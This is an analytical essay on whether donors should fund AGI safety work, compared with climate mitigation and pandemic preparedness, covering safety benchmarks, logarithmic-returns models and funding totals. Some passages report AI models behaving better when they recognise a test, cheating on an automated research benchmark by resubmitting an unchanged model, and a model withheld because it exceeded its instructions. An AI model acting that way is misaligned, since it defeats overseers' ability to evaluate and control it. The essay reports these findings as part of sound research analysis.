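Governments can require precautions that companies would not take voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, sets transparency and safety requirements for general-purpose AI models. A code of practice published in 2025 gives developers of the most advanced models guidance on testing, security and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for companies' safety plans and incident reports.

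Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to say in detail how these laws would affect companies' practices, let alone the resulting risks. Companies' record on voluntary promises is a reason for some caution. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models, but outsiders have rarely checked whether companies follow them. A study of earlier commitments found that companies had kept some promises much better than others. Most plans also lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that aviation and nuclear power use. So even if companies followed their plans fully, a donor could not tell from that how much safer people had become.

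Dickens, who reviewed AI advocacy for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, argues that donors should put more money into getting safety measures adopted. Research can lower the risk only if companies or governments use it, yet he roughly estimates that work on adoption gets less than a tenth as much funding as research. This is a reasonable case that advocacy is neglected, although Dickens spent only three months on the report and has no background in policy.

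The success of advocacy is hard to predict. Dickens is encouraged that SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, passed the state legislature and failed only because the governor vetoed it. As with the Inflation Reduction Act, the outcome depended on one politician.

### Whether the change lasts in stronger systems

An AGI catastrophe would involve systems more capable than those researchers could test in 2026. Researchers can instead develop a method on a weaker model and then try it on a stronger one. Chen and colleagues applied their methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the originals, and the improvements held for all ten failures.

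Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in tests of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. This is encouraging because people may need weaker AI systems to help make stronger ones safe. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were very close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index, and the early version had already received some safety-related training. Chen and colleagues did not check whether their improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

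Larger models also make tests less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Suppose researchers run 100 tests and see one failure. If the model recognised 90 of the tests and behaved well in all of them, the failure came from the other ten, and the failure rate in real use could be nearer 10% than 1%.

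For the experiment with Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more likely to detect that it was being tested. This stops the training from making the model better at detecting tests, but it does not remove whatever ability the model already had.

If AI systems take over more of the research, people may also find mistakes harder to notice. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry most about a case in which nobody intends harm, but AI systems produce convincing research with errors that neither people nor other AI systems detect, and developers wrongly conclude that their next system is safe. This could be worse than finding no solution, since developers who know they have failed can hold the system back.

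The experiment by Chen and colleagues largely avoids this danger because it used benchmarks, rather than human judgement, to determine which methods worked. Monitoring still found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of these were resubmissions of an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score by chance, and none became a reported result. Much of the remaining work on AGI safety has no benchmark that could catch such errors.

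### What safety scores measure

A safety score can rise because a model has become more capable. For example, a better-informed model will make fewer false statements, even if no one has tried to make it honest. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting such gains as progress on safety.

They gave 26 chat models 12 tests of general ability and combined the results into one ability score per model. They then compared the models' ranking by ability with their rankings on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. In the table, a higher safety score always means safer behaviour.

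| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

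The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the top three safety benchmarks are hard to tell apart from ability tests. This raises the problem of additionality. If a score would have risen anyway when companies built their next model, a donor who paid for research on it may have achieved no more than someone who buys carbon credits from a wind farm that already had funding. The negative correlations suggest that some scores would not have improved anyway. More capable models were more sycophantic, so progress in general ability was not going to solve that problem by itself.

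Later studies support the general worry but show that it does not apply to every score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of an AI system's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. When safe and unsafe records were given equal weight, models' scores had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.16 when the scoring counted only how often a model recognised safe records. Under the official scoring method, a program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models tested, although all five could tell safe from unsafe to some extent.

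Wang and colleagues also show that small samples can mislead. Their correlation was 0.85 with nine models and fell to 0.16 with 20. Ren and colleagues used 26 models, so their exact figures could also shift with a different set.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that benchmarks meant to measure the same safety property often rank models differently. Scores on one widely used test of social bias correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, and it is often the only bias test that companies report for new models. A donor who funds work to raise a safety score might therefore be paying to improve something other than the property the benchmark is named after.

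These studies compare different models, while a safety experiment usually compares one model before and after training. Ren and colleagues give the example of a measure of how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. It mostly reflects accuracy when researchers compare different models, but it can still work well for comparing methods on a single model. The worry therefore applies less to the results of Chen and colleagues, who trained the same model in different ways and checked its abilities separately. It applies most when a company cites a higher score as evidence that its new model is safer than the last.

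### From a score to a lower risk

Even a test that measures the right property does not show how much harm a better score prevents. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% mainly reported the share of tests a model passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between more and less serious harms. They point out that halving a model's score for toxic language does not necessarily halve the harm it causes.

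One suggested method is to multiply the share of harmful requests that a model accepts by how common such requests are in real use. In one example, a model refused 95.1% of test requests for hateful content, and such requests made up about 0.14% of requests in a collection of real conversations. On these figures, the model would accept about 7 hateful requests for every 100,000 requests of any kind. This is more useful than a test score alone for estimating actual harm, but it leaves out what people do with the answers.

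Nobody can do the same for an AGI catastrophe, which has never happened and so has no observed frequency. Researchers also don't know which failures would lead to one. They can count how often current systems deceive people in tests, but they would also need to know how often deception by a much more capable system would end in disaster, and how much a given improvement would change that. A failure nobody has thought of may matter more, and 81% of the benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed test only for known dangers.

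A donor can still estimate this final effect numerically, but the estimate will be a judgement. Experiments on present systems can inform that judgement but can't test it directly.

### Whether safety research helps or harms

Some safety research makes AI more useful, which could attract customers and investment and so speed up development. Suppose a project lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points but also brings AGI forward by a month. The project helps on balance if an extra month of preparation would have lowered the chance by 0.1 points, but does harm if that month would have lowered it by 0.3 points.

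Safety funding could do harm if the research it pays for also makes AI more capable. The main method companies use to make chatbots helpful trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, and developers also use it to make models safer. People prefer capable assistants, so this training can also make a model more capable. Ren and colleagues report a similar objection to research on supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check. Developers will need good feedback to train such systems at all, so this research might remove an obstacle to building them.

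GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates the concern. It stayed off the market because it tended to exceed its instructions. If researchers had found a way to correct this, OpenAI could have released a more persistent and independent system on schedule. That might have been safe, but if the correction had worked only in tests, the research would have led to the release of a more dangerous product.

Advocacy can backfire too. Dickens thinks a lot of past advocacy on AI risk did, because it told people how important AI would be, which encouraged them to build it. He thinks campaigners can avoid this by emphasising the technology's danger rather than its importance.

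The opposing argument is that companies already have strong commercial reasons to make their systems useful, so donors add little to that effort, and ending their grants would not stop the companies. Some of the most valuable safety work also does not obviously help development. Tests that reveal a dangerous flaw can delay a product, as OpenAI's did, and removing knowledge of biological weapons from a model makes it less capable. Chen and colleagues reported ten methods that reduced bad behaviour while largely preserving general ability, although they checked for losses of ability and not for gains.

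If companies would have made a system more useful without the donor's research, they might also have made it safer without it, since the same method often does both. A donor therefore can't dismiss the faster development as inevitable while taking full credit for the added safety. Research that companies have little reason to fund themselves, such as independent testing, is a better choice because it is less likely to have happened anyway and less likely to speed up development.

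The size of the acceleration remains a matter of judgement. Neither Ren and colleagues nor Dickens measured how much earlier any AI system arrived because of safety research or advocacy. Carefully chosen work seems likely to help on balance, but this is much less certain than the claim that cutting emissions reduces warming.

### Safety work as ordinary engineering

Much safety research has benefits that do not depend on AGI. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as a corrupted image that confuses a classifier. Others dealt with deliberate attacks or with keeping a machine within safe limits while it learns. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see this research as a continuation of safety engineering in fields like aviation and medicine, and argue that people can support it without believing predictions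 of human extinction.

Some money for AI safety can achieve something even if the speculative catastrophe is not real. For example, a method that makes a medical system more reliable helps patients now, and researchers can measure the improvement in the usual way.

However, the research covered by the review is probably more ordinary than the work AGI safety donors typically consider. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched mainly for peer-reviewed papers up to November 2023, using broad terms such as "robust". They left out online forums and most papers without peer review, where researchers discuss catastrophic risks much more.

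Companies and public funders already have reason to support research with immediate benefits, so a donation is less likely to fund work that wouldn't otherwise happen. Present benefits also justify only part of the priority that advocates claim for AGI safety. A donor who values the research for making medical software more reliable should compare it with other ways of helping patients. To rank it above climate mitigation because it might prevent a catastrophe, the donor still has to estimate its effect on the risk of that catastrophe.

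### Comparison with climate policy advocacy

Climate policy advocacy is the closest comparison to AI safety funding, because donors to both rely on a chain of events they can't fully observe. The table compares the two chains. Three of the climate figures are Founders Pledge's estimates.

| Question | Climate policy advocacy | AGI safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Would the work have happened anyway? | Uncertain by a factor of about 3 | No comparable estimate, and companies do some of the work themselves |
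| Did it change a decision? | Uncertain by a factor of at least 10 | Safety tests stopped one release, but the donors' share is unknown |
| Did the decision have the intended effect? | Evaluators can compare emissions with an estimate of what they would have been | Experiments show better behaviour, but it is too early to judge the new laws |
| Does the effect spread or last? | Uncertain by a factor of 10, with solar power as a known success | Some methods worked in models up to 4.7 times larger |
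| How much harm does it prevent? | Estimates run from about $46 to more than $1,000 a tonne | No estimate based on observed outcomes |
| Could success make things worse? | Very unlikely to increase warming | Possible, if it speeds up development |

The two causes are most alike in the early steps, where donors to both struggle to show that their money changed a decision. AGI safety has a practical advantage because researchers can try a training method within hours, while climate campaigners may wait years to learn whether a law has reduced emissions. And because a few companies develop the most advanced AI systems, persuading one of them can affect a large part of the industry.

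The differences grow towards the end of the chain from spending to outcomes. Evaluators of a climate policy can estimate the tonnes of emissions avoided, although the value of each tonne is disputed. At the same point, evaluators of AGI safety work have a benchmark score and no agreed way to convert it into a lower chance of catastrophe.

Doubt about whether AGI safety work helps or harms also makes it harder to rank grants without knowing their absolute effects, as Founders Pledge does for climate. Suppose one of two AGI safety grants would improve the behaviour of AI systems three times as much as the other. A funder who ranked them by that improvement would choose the first. It would be three times as good as the second if better behaviour lowers the chance of catastrophe, but could be three times as harmful if better behaviour mainly leads companies to release powerful systems sooner.

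## Estimating returns when a problem's difficulty is unknown

AGI safety donors, like some other funders, have to guess whether their spending will lead to success. Nobody knows what it would cost to build a fusion reactor that can compete with other power stations, or to settle the Goldbach conjecture, a claim about prime numbers that mathematicians have tried to prove since 1742. Giving every child a laptop would also be expensive, but people could estimate that cost fairly well. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, published by the Global Priorities Project in 2014, proposes a method for problems whose cost is hard to estimate.

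### The model

The model assumes that people solve a problem once they have spent a total of D on it, and that they gain nothing before then. Nobody knows D, even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt's rough test is that no tenfold range, such as $10 million to $100 million, should have more than about a 30% chance of containing D.

Someone who knows this little has little reason to think that D is more likely to lie between $1 million and $2 million than between $100 million and $200 million. The simplest assumption is that D is equally likely to fall within each doubling of cost between x, the lowest plausible cost, and y, the highest.

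The range from x to y contains log₂(y/x) doublings, and spending a total of z covers log₂(z/x) of them. The chance of success by z is the share covered. Dividing one logarithm by another gives the same answer in any base, so natural logarithms (ln) will do:

> chance of success by z = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Suppose that D, the total spending needed to solve the problem, lies between x = $1 million and y = $1,024 million. This range spans ten doublings, and D has a 10% chance of falling in each. Spending $32 million covers the first five doublings, so it gives a 50% chance of success. Increasing the total to $64 million adds 10 percentage points. Going from $512 million to $1,024 million also adds 10 points, but costs 16 times as much. These returns are logarithmic because each doubling of total spending raises the chance of success by the same amount.

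The effect of one more dollar is the slope of this formula. When z rises by one unit, ln(z/x) rises by about 1/z, while ln(y/x) stays the same:

> chance from one more unit at z = 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x))

In the example, another $1 million raises the chance of success by about 0.45 percentage points when $32 million has already been spent, and by about 0.03 points when $512 million has. This is a reason to count what others have already spent, because the next dollar is a tenth as likely to make the difference if the total is ten times larger.

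These are the chances before anyone starts work. If people have spent z without success, they know that D is greater than z. They can rule out the doublings already covered and share the probability among the rest, which means replacing x with z:

> chance from one more unit after z without success = 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z))

After $32 million without success, five doublings remain, each with a 20% chance. The next $1 million now adds 0.9 points instead of 0.45.

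Each failed doubling makes the next more likely to succeed because the model assumes that the problem is certain to be solved by the time spending reaches y. After $512 million without success, only one doubling remains, so its chance of success is 100%. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. Under it, the chance that the next unit of spending solves the problem is α/z, where α is a constant that is lower for harder kinds of problem. If α is 0.15, the next doubling has about a 10% chance of success however many have failed. Both versions divide by z, so they treat existing spending the same way. Cotton-Barratt suspects that people can estimate a highest plausible cost more sensibly than they can estimate α.

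### What an earlier fusion reactor is worth

Cotton-Barratt later turned the model into a quick formula for the value of an extra dollar and tried it on nuclear fusion:

> benefit per extra dollar = (p × B) ÷ (R × ln(y/z))

Here R is the field's current annual spending, B is the annual benefit of a solution, and p is the chance of finding one by the time total spending has grown from z to y. The formula follows if spending grows at a steady rate:

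1. An extra dollar today leaves the total one dollar higher at every later date. If the field is spending R₁ a year when the solution comes, it comes 1/R₁ of a year sooner, which is worth B/R₁.
2. By the 1/z rule, the chance that the solution comes in that year is p/ln(y/z) multiplied by R₁/z₁, where z₁ is the total by then.
3. Multiplying the two cancels R₁ and leaves (p × B)/ln(y/z) × 1/z₁ for each future year.
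4. If the total grows at a rate g, adding up 1/z₁ over all future years gives 1/(g × z). But g × z is what the field adds to its total in a year, which is R.

For fusion, Cotton-Barratt put R at $5 billion. A quick search had given him $1.5 billion, which he raised to allow for contributions other than money. He put B at $1,000 billion, a little over 1% of the world economy, and admitted that this was guesswork. He gave a 50% chance of success by the time people had spent 100 times as much as they had so far. Since ln 100 is about 4.6, the result is:

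> (0.5 × $1,000 billion) ÷ ($5 billion × 4.6) ≈ $22 per dollar

The logarithm makes the result fairly insensitive to the number that is hardest to guess. If the 50% chance required 1,000 times past spending instead of 100 times, the benefit would fall only from $22 to about $14. But the result is proportional to the annual benefit, so if the true figure were a tenth of the guess, the result would be $2.20. Cotton-Barratt treated $22 as a sign that the world might be spending too little on fusion and that someone should repeat the calculation with better numbers.

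### An invented example for AI safety

Suppose that people have spent $1 billion on AI safety so far, and that a donor gives them a 20% chance of solving the problem by the time the total reaches 100 times that. These figures are invented. Doubling the total to $2 billion would then raise the chance of success by:

> 0.2 × ln 2 ÷ ln 100 = 0.2 × 0.693 ÷ 4.605 ≈ 0.03, or 3 percentage points

The next $1 million would raise the chance of a solution by about 0.004 percentage points, or roughly 1 in 23,000. Whether that is a good use of money depends on how much good a solution would do.

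A confident guess about D can greatly overstate what more money would achieve. For a donor as unsure as the one in the example, the next $1 billion has about a 3% chance of changing the outcome. In the other cases, the problem needs even more money or has no affordable solution. Someone certain that the field is $1 billion short of a solution would put that chance at 100%.

The fusion formula does not carry over to AI safety because it measures the value of finding a solution sooner. A fusion reactor that arrives a year earlier provides an extra year of energy, and one that arrives late is still useful. A method for making AGI safe may be worthless if it arrives after the catastrophe. An estimate for AI safety therefore has to consider whether people will find the solution before a deadline, which depends on the total resources spent by then.

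Suppose others will have spent $10 billion by the time AGI arrives. On the same invented odds, an extra $1 million today adds only about 0.0004 points, a tenth of the earlier figure, because it adds to a final total of $10 billion rather than the present $1 billion. A donor who looks only at past spending in a fast-growing field can therefore overestimate the effect of a gift. Early money may still be worth more than late money if it trains researchers who attract later funding, or if some research takes years however much people spend on it.

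### How far problems differ in tractability

Some people accept that AI is the larger problem but think climate mitigation is so much more tractable that it should come first. In 2022 Thomas Kwa used logarithmic returns to argue that tractability rarely differs enough between problems to support this reasoning. He thought the tractability of most problems people seriously consider lies within a hundredfold range.

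Kwa starts from a baseline problem that has a 10% chance of being solved if the resources spent on it double. A problem ten times less tractable would have a 1% chance per doubling, so a 10% chance would take about ten doublings, or 1,000 times the resources. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that. He thinks that with 1,000 times the resources, humanity would have far more than a 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars or proving the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. A single doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but people rarely find a problem that easy that is also large and still unsolved.

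By comparison, 80,000 Hours' scale for scoring tractability covers a factor of 10,000. The invented AI safety example, at 3% per doubling, is well inside Kwa's range. To put AI safety below that range, a sceptic would have to believe that even 100 times the resources would give less than about a 7% chance of success.

Kwa allows for three kinds of exception. Researchers may not know how to begin, as with teleportation. The laws of nature may rule out a solution. And some work has returns that do not depend on how much people have already done. For example, when clearing a heap of rubbish from a garden, each load takes about the same effort.

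The difficulty of some climate mitigation work is predictable, since building the thousandth wind farm is much like building the hundredth. Researchers might lack a plan for solving AGI safety. In 2022 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk, saw no promising approach to the core of the problem. Chen and colleagues have since reduced ten specific failures in AI models, so researchers do have approaches to parts of the problem, but nobody knows whether those parts include the core.

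The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. If they are not, the chance of success from the next doubling could be almost anything. Kwa also assumes that effort never makes a problem worse, which some people dispute for AGI safety. His argument is best treated as a reason to ask anyone who claims a very large gap in tractability which exception applies.

### Where logarithmic returns fail

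The basic model assumes that a solution exists. In the discussion under the Global Priorities Project article, Cotton-Barratt suggests multiplying the value of the work by the probability that the problem can be solved. If a donor's figure of 3 points assumes that AI safety can be solved, but the donor thinks there is a 50% chance of that, the figure falls to 1.5 points.

This also removes the strange optimism after repeated failure, because each failure still helps to narrow down D but also makes it less likely that D exists. In the example with ten doublings, suppose the problem initially had only a 50% chance of being soluble, so that each doubling had a 5% chance of success. After five failures, the probability that the problem is soluble drops to one in three, and each remaining doubling has about a 7% chance of success. After nine failures, the last doubling has about a 9% chance, compared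 with 100% in the original model.

Some problems need a minimum effort before there is any chance of success. Doubling spending on COVID-19 vaccines from $1 million to $2 million would not have vaccinated the world, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have helped a great deal. Cotton-Barratt accepts that returns will not be logarithmic near the start if part of the work has a known cost. AGI safety may have such a part, because after a research breakthrough developers would still have to build the method into their systems, test it and persuade others to adopt it. A small early grant would then achieve little by itself, though it could still attract later funding.

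The reverse can happen when people know a slow and expensive solution and hope for a cheaper one. Most of the uncertainty is then about how far the cost could fall below that of the known solution. Climate mitigation resembles this case. People broadly know how to replace fossil fuels in electricity and cars, and what it would cost, while donors who support new technologies are looking for a cheaper way.

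A problem may also be likely to be either very easy or very hard, with little chance of anything in between. *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (Forethought, 2026) gives the example of a campaigner who thinks a bill has an even chance of passing a city council. If the councillors are undecided, lobbying may well change the result. If they will follow a decision the mayor has already made, lobbying is nearly useless, even though the campaigner, who doesn't know the decision, still thinks the chance is even.

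Forethought assumes that a given effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor whatever the starting odds. For a small effort, the gain in probability is then proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the true chance of success without the effort. That product is 0.25 if p is 50%, but only about 0.01 if p is 1% or 99%. Two donors could both put the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe at 50% for different reasons. One is sure the true chance is 50%, while the other thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 99%. The first donor should expect the same work to raise the chance of success by about 25 times as much as the second should.

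In terms of the 2014 model, the second donor thinks that D is either well below what people will spend anyway or far beyond what they could spend. Forethought takes this possibility seriously for AI, where the danger might be as easy to avert as the millennium bug (the computer date problem of 2000) or nearly impossible to avert. But it finds only a moderate effect in the case it studies most closely, whether a civilisation that survives goes on to flourish. Its best guess is that allowing for hidden difficulty cuts the value of extra effort there by about 60%. It expects a smaller cut for work on survival, partly because near misses with nuclear weapons show that survival was never guaranteed.

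AGI safety is also a field with many separate problems, and progress on some may be useful even if others remain unsolved. Cotton-Barratt argues that returns should be roughly logarithmic across a whole field too, because people tend to take the cheapest opportunities first. As evidence, he notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each decade stayed roughly constant while research spending grew exponentially. If each doubling of resources brings the same amount of progress, exponential spending should produce steady progress.

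However, he expects returns to be higher than this in a young field and lower in one that is nearly finished. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic returns in mature sciences but a square-root pattern in young ones. Quadrupling total spending halves the return on the next dollar under the square-root pattern and cuts it to a quarter under the logarithmic one. AGI safety is young, so its recent growth may have reduced returns less than the 1/z rule implies. But the study counted leading researchers, and their number is an uncertain guide to how much a field has achieved.

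Past progress in a field can also be used to estimate returns without guessing D. In Cotton-Barratt's medical example, research spending grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, so each 3% increase in total resources adds about 0.6 months of healthy life. AGI safety donors have no such record of progress.

### What each field receives

To apply the 1/z rule, a donor needs to know what others spend. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes et al., 2026), a report by the research organisation Climate Policy Initiative, estimates that the world invested $2.0 trillion in climate projects in 2024, of which $1.9 trillion went to mitigation alone. The report's preliminary total for 2025 is $2.06 trillion.

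Most of this money is investment, often for profit. The 2024 total includes $111 billion that households spent on battery electric cars and $572 billion from banks and other commercial financial institutions. It excludes the resale of existing assets, as well as guarantees and insurance, which may never lead to a payment. Private sources supplied more than $1.2 trillion. Governments supplied $140 billion directly, and most of the other public money came from state-owned companies and public banks, largely as loans. India's *Methodological Considerations on the Climate Policy Initiative's Global Landscape of Climate Finance* questions whether the scope, methods and data support the total, and India wants the figure examined more closely before the United Nations relies on it.

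Philanthropy is a tiny part of the total. Foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to climate mitigation in 2024, about 2.1% of all charitable giving, according to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026). Menon and Dooley (2026), in *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*, put the foundations' share at $6 billion, 30% more than in 2023.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by the charitable funding platform Manifund, lists the main philanthropic funders of AI safety. Its figures add up to about $566 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Many are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. More than half of the 2026 total is $1 billion that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving has set aside for catastrophic risks in general, not only AI. Another $250 million is expected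 from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, but by November it had not published a list of its AI grants.

Little of the increase came from new donors. A July edition of *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) notes that the large funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for years. More money from existing funders can still change the return on a gift. In the invented example, adding $1.85 billion to the first $1 billion would cut the effect of the next dollar by almost two-thirds.

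| Kind of money | Climate | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations and charitable funds | $6 billion (2024) | $0.57 billion (2025), $1.85 billion expected (2026) |
| Foundations and individual donors | $11.7–18.4 billion (2024) | No separate total |
| Direct government spending | $140 billion (2024) | No total |
| All investment, public and private | $2.0 trillion (2024) | No total |

Dividing all mitigation finance by AI safety philanthropy suggests that AI safety is more than 3,000 times as neglected as climate mitigation using the 2025 figure, or about 1,000 times using the 2026 figure. The ratio compares electric car purchases and bank loans with research grants. It also excludes what AI companies spend on making their own products safe, although the climate total includes comparable corporate spending.

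The difference is much smaller when only philanthropic funding is compared. Foundations gave about 11 times as much to climate in 2024 as the listed funders gave to AI safety in 2025, and about three times as much as those funders expected to give in 2026. Including individual climate donors raises these ratios to 21–33 and 6–10, but these higher ratios overstate the difference because the AI list covers only organised funders.

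Public spending is harder to compare. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, runs a fund of more than £27 million for AI alignment research, but companies and charities also pay into it. Even if governments had supplied all of it, it would be well below a thousandth of direct government spending on climate. A fair comparison would also include the budgets of this institute and similar ones in other countries.

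The choice of spending total affects what a donor can conclude. A 1,000-fold difference in neglectedness would outweigh any difference in tractability within Kwa's range, but a 3- to 30-fold difference would not. A donor who compares only philanthropic spending therefore also needs a view on how tractable each problem is and how much good solving it would do.

The three-factor formula multiplies scale, tractability and neglectedness. It works with either all mitigation finance or foundation giving alone as the total, as long as the donor uses the same total for both tractability and neglectedness. A 1% increase in all mitigation finance is $19 billion, while a 1% increase in foundation giving is $60 million. The smaller sum would solve a much smaller share of the problem, unless advocacy gives it unusual influence.

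### Measuring neglectedness against need

Some defenders of climate mitigation think existing spending is the wrong measure of neglectedness. In *Updated Climate Change Problem Profile*, Hare Robertson (2019) objected to the low score, 2 out of 12, that 80,000 Hours then gave climate change for neglectedness. He asked readers to imagine two problems that each receive $50, one costing $100 in total to solve and the other $200. In his view, the second is more neglected because it is further from being fully funded.

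This measure makes climate look much more neglected. Abraham and colleagues estimate that mitigation needs an average of $7.8 trillion a year between 2025 and 2030, about four times what it received in 2024. If finance keeps growing at its recent 7% a year, it will not reach even their lowest estimate of the need, $6.2 trillion a year, until the 2040s. Given this shortfall, some people may find it strange to call the problem crowded, even though it already receives a lot of money.

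A commenter on Hare Robertson's article replied that giving expensive problems a higher score takes the cost out of cost-effectiveness. Suppose two problems are equally bad, but one costs $100 to solve and the other $200, and each dollar solves an equal share of its problem. The next dollar solves 1% of the $100 problem but only 0.5% of the $200 one, so the cheaper problem is the better choice even though the other has a larger funding gap. If solving the $200 problem would do twice as much good, a dollar would be equally valuable on either, but the donor has already counted that extra good under scale.

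A large unmet need suggests that good opportunities remain. For work with steady returns, past spending is a poor guide to what the next dollar will achieve. A donor who wants to fund wind farms or the sealing of methane leaks can rely on the current cost per tonne and largely ignore the $1.9 trillion. Existing funding matters more to a donor who wants to support advocacy or research, where others may already have taken the best opportunities.

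Hare Robertson also argued that climate was more tractable than 80,000 Hours had allowed. He compared the cost of 80 known solutions with existing investment, and estimated that doubling the investment would solve between 10% and 100% of the problem. Climate finance doubled from $1.0 trillion in 2019 to $2.0 trillion in 2024, but global emissions did not fall. This is an imperfect test of his estimate, because emissions would probably have been higher without the money and much of the new equipment will run for decades, but it makes the upper end hard to believe.

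Measuring each field's funding against its need does not settle the comparison between climate and AI safety either, because nobody knows how much funding AI safety needs. In the invented example, even 100 times past spending would give only a 20% chance of success, so AI safety could be further from having enough funding than climate is.

Need and existing funding also vary widely within climate mitigation. Abraham and colleagues report that energy, transport and buildings receive nearly 95% of mitigation finance. In 2024, only $29 billion of climate finance went to industry and $21 billion to farming, forestry and fisheries, although both could cut emissions substantially. An additional dollar in these areas would add to a much smaller pool of existing funding.

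## Using pandemic preparedness as a precedent

Donors can only guess at the return on AGI safety work, so much of the case for it rests on a comparison with pandemic preparedness. Few people now think governments prepared too much for COVID-19. How strongly this supports spending on AGI safety depends on what people knew about pandemics beforehand and what their preparations achieved.

### What people knew before 2020

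Specialists had been thinking about pandemics long before COVID-19, even if the public had not. According to *Global health 2050*, there were at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks between the 1918 influenza pandemic and COVID-19. One of those outbreaks, the 2003 SARS epidemic, cost the world economy $30 billion in four months, as the economist Lawrence Summers pointed out in *Using the lessons of economics to stop global pandemics before they start*.

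Two years before COVID-19 appeared, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, estimated the expected loss from influenza pandemics. They added up the expected losses at each level of severity, as insurers do for floods. Six moderate influenza pandemics since the 1700s had each killed a share of the world's population equivalent to between 2 and 6 million people in 2017. One such pandemic about every 50 years, with 4 million deaths, would average 80,000 deaths a year. Their full estimate was 720,000 deaths a year, with most of the expected loss coming from rarer and much deadlier pandemics like that of 1918, which killed at least 1% of the world's population.

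To express deaths in money, they used the value of a statistical life, which is the average amount that people or governments pay to reduce risks for each death prevented. If 10,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, that value is $1 million. They estimated an expected loss of about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of world income. Earlier studies that counted only lost income had estimated about $80 billion.

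Fan and colleagues compared their estimate of 0.6% with the IPCC's range for the cost of global warming, which was 0.2% to 2% of world income. The comparison is rough, since many climate estimates left out the value of lives, but economists already had grounds for treating pandemics and global warming as problems of similar size.

Governments had not prepared on that scale. The Global Health Security (GHS) Index, published in October 2019, scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The average score was 40.

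### How often severe pandemics happen

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) estimates pandemic risk from records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. It excludes later outbreaks because vaccines and new treatments cut many of them short. For the 182 epidemics with known death tolls, it calculates intensity by dividing deaths by the epidemic's duration and the world's population.

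Among the more intense epidemics, a tenfold increase in intensity makes an epidemic only about five times less likely. Each tenfold range of intensity therefore adds about twice as much expected harm as the range below it, and only the size of the human population keeps the total finite. So the expected loss depends heavily on pandemics worse than any on record.

Marani and colleagues then combined these intensities with the number of epidemics that broke out each year between 2000 and 2019.

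| Epidemic at least as intense as | Average interval |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 59 years |
| COVID-19 with eight times the deaths, as might have happened without lockdowns and other controls | 209 years |
| The influenza pandemic of 1918 | 400 years |

These base rates are less certain than they appear. The range of 55 to 64 years that Marani and colleagues give for the first interval accounts only for errors in the historical records. The rate at which new diseases emerge also changes. If it tripled, which they consider possible within decades, an epidemic like that of 1918 would occur every 127 years on average. Fan and colleagues cite an insurance industry model that put the annual risk of influenza on the 1918 scale at 0.5% to 1%, two to four times Marani and colleagues' figure.

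### Comparing the loss with the cost of preparing

Preparation is worth its price if it satisfies this condition:

> annual probability × loss × share of the loss prevented > annual cost of preparing

BFI's *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (2022), a brief from an economics institute at the University of Chicago, puts the output lost to COVID-19 at nearly $14 trillion by 2024. With one such pandemic every 59 years, the expected loss is:

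> $14 trillion ÷ 59 ≈ $237 billion a year

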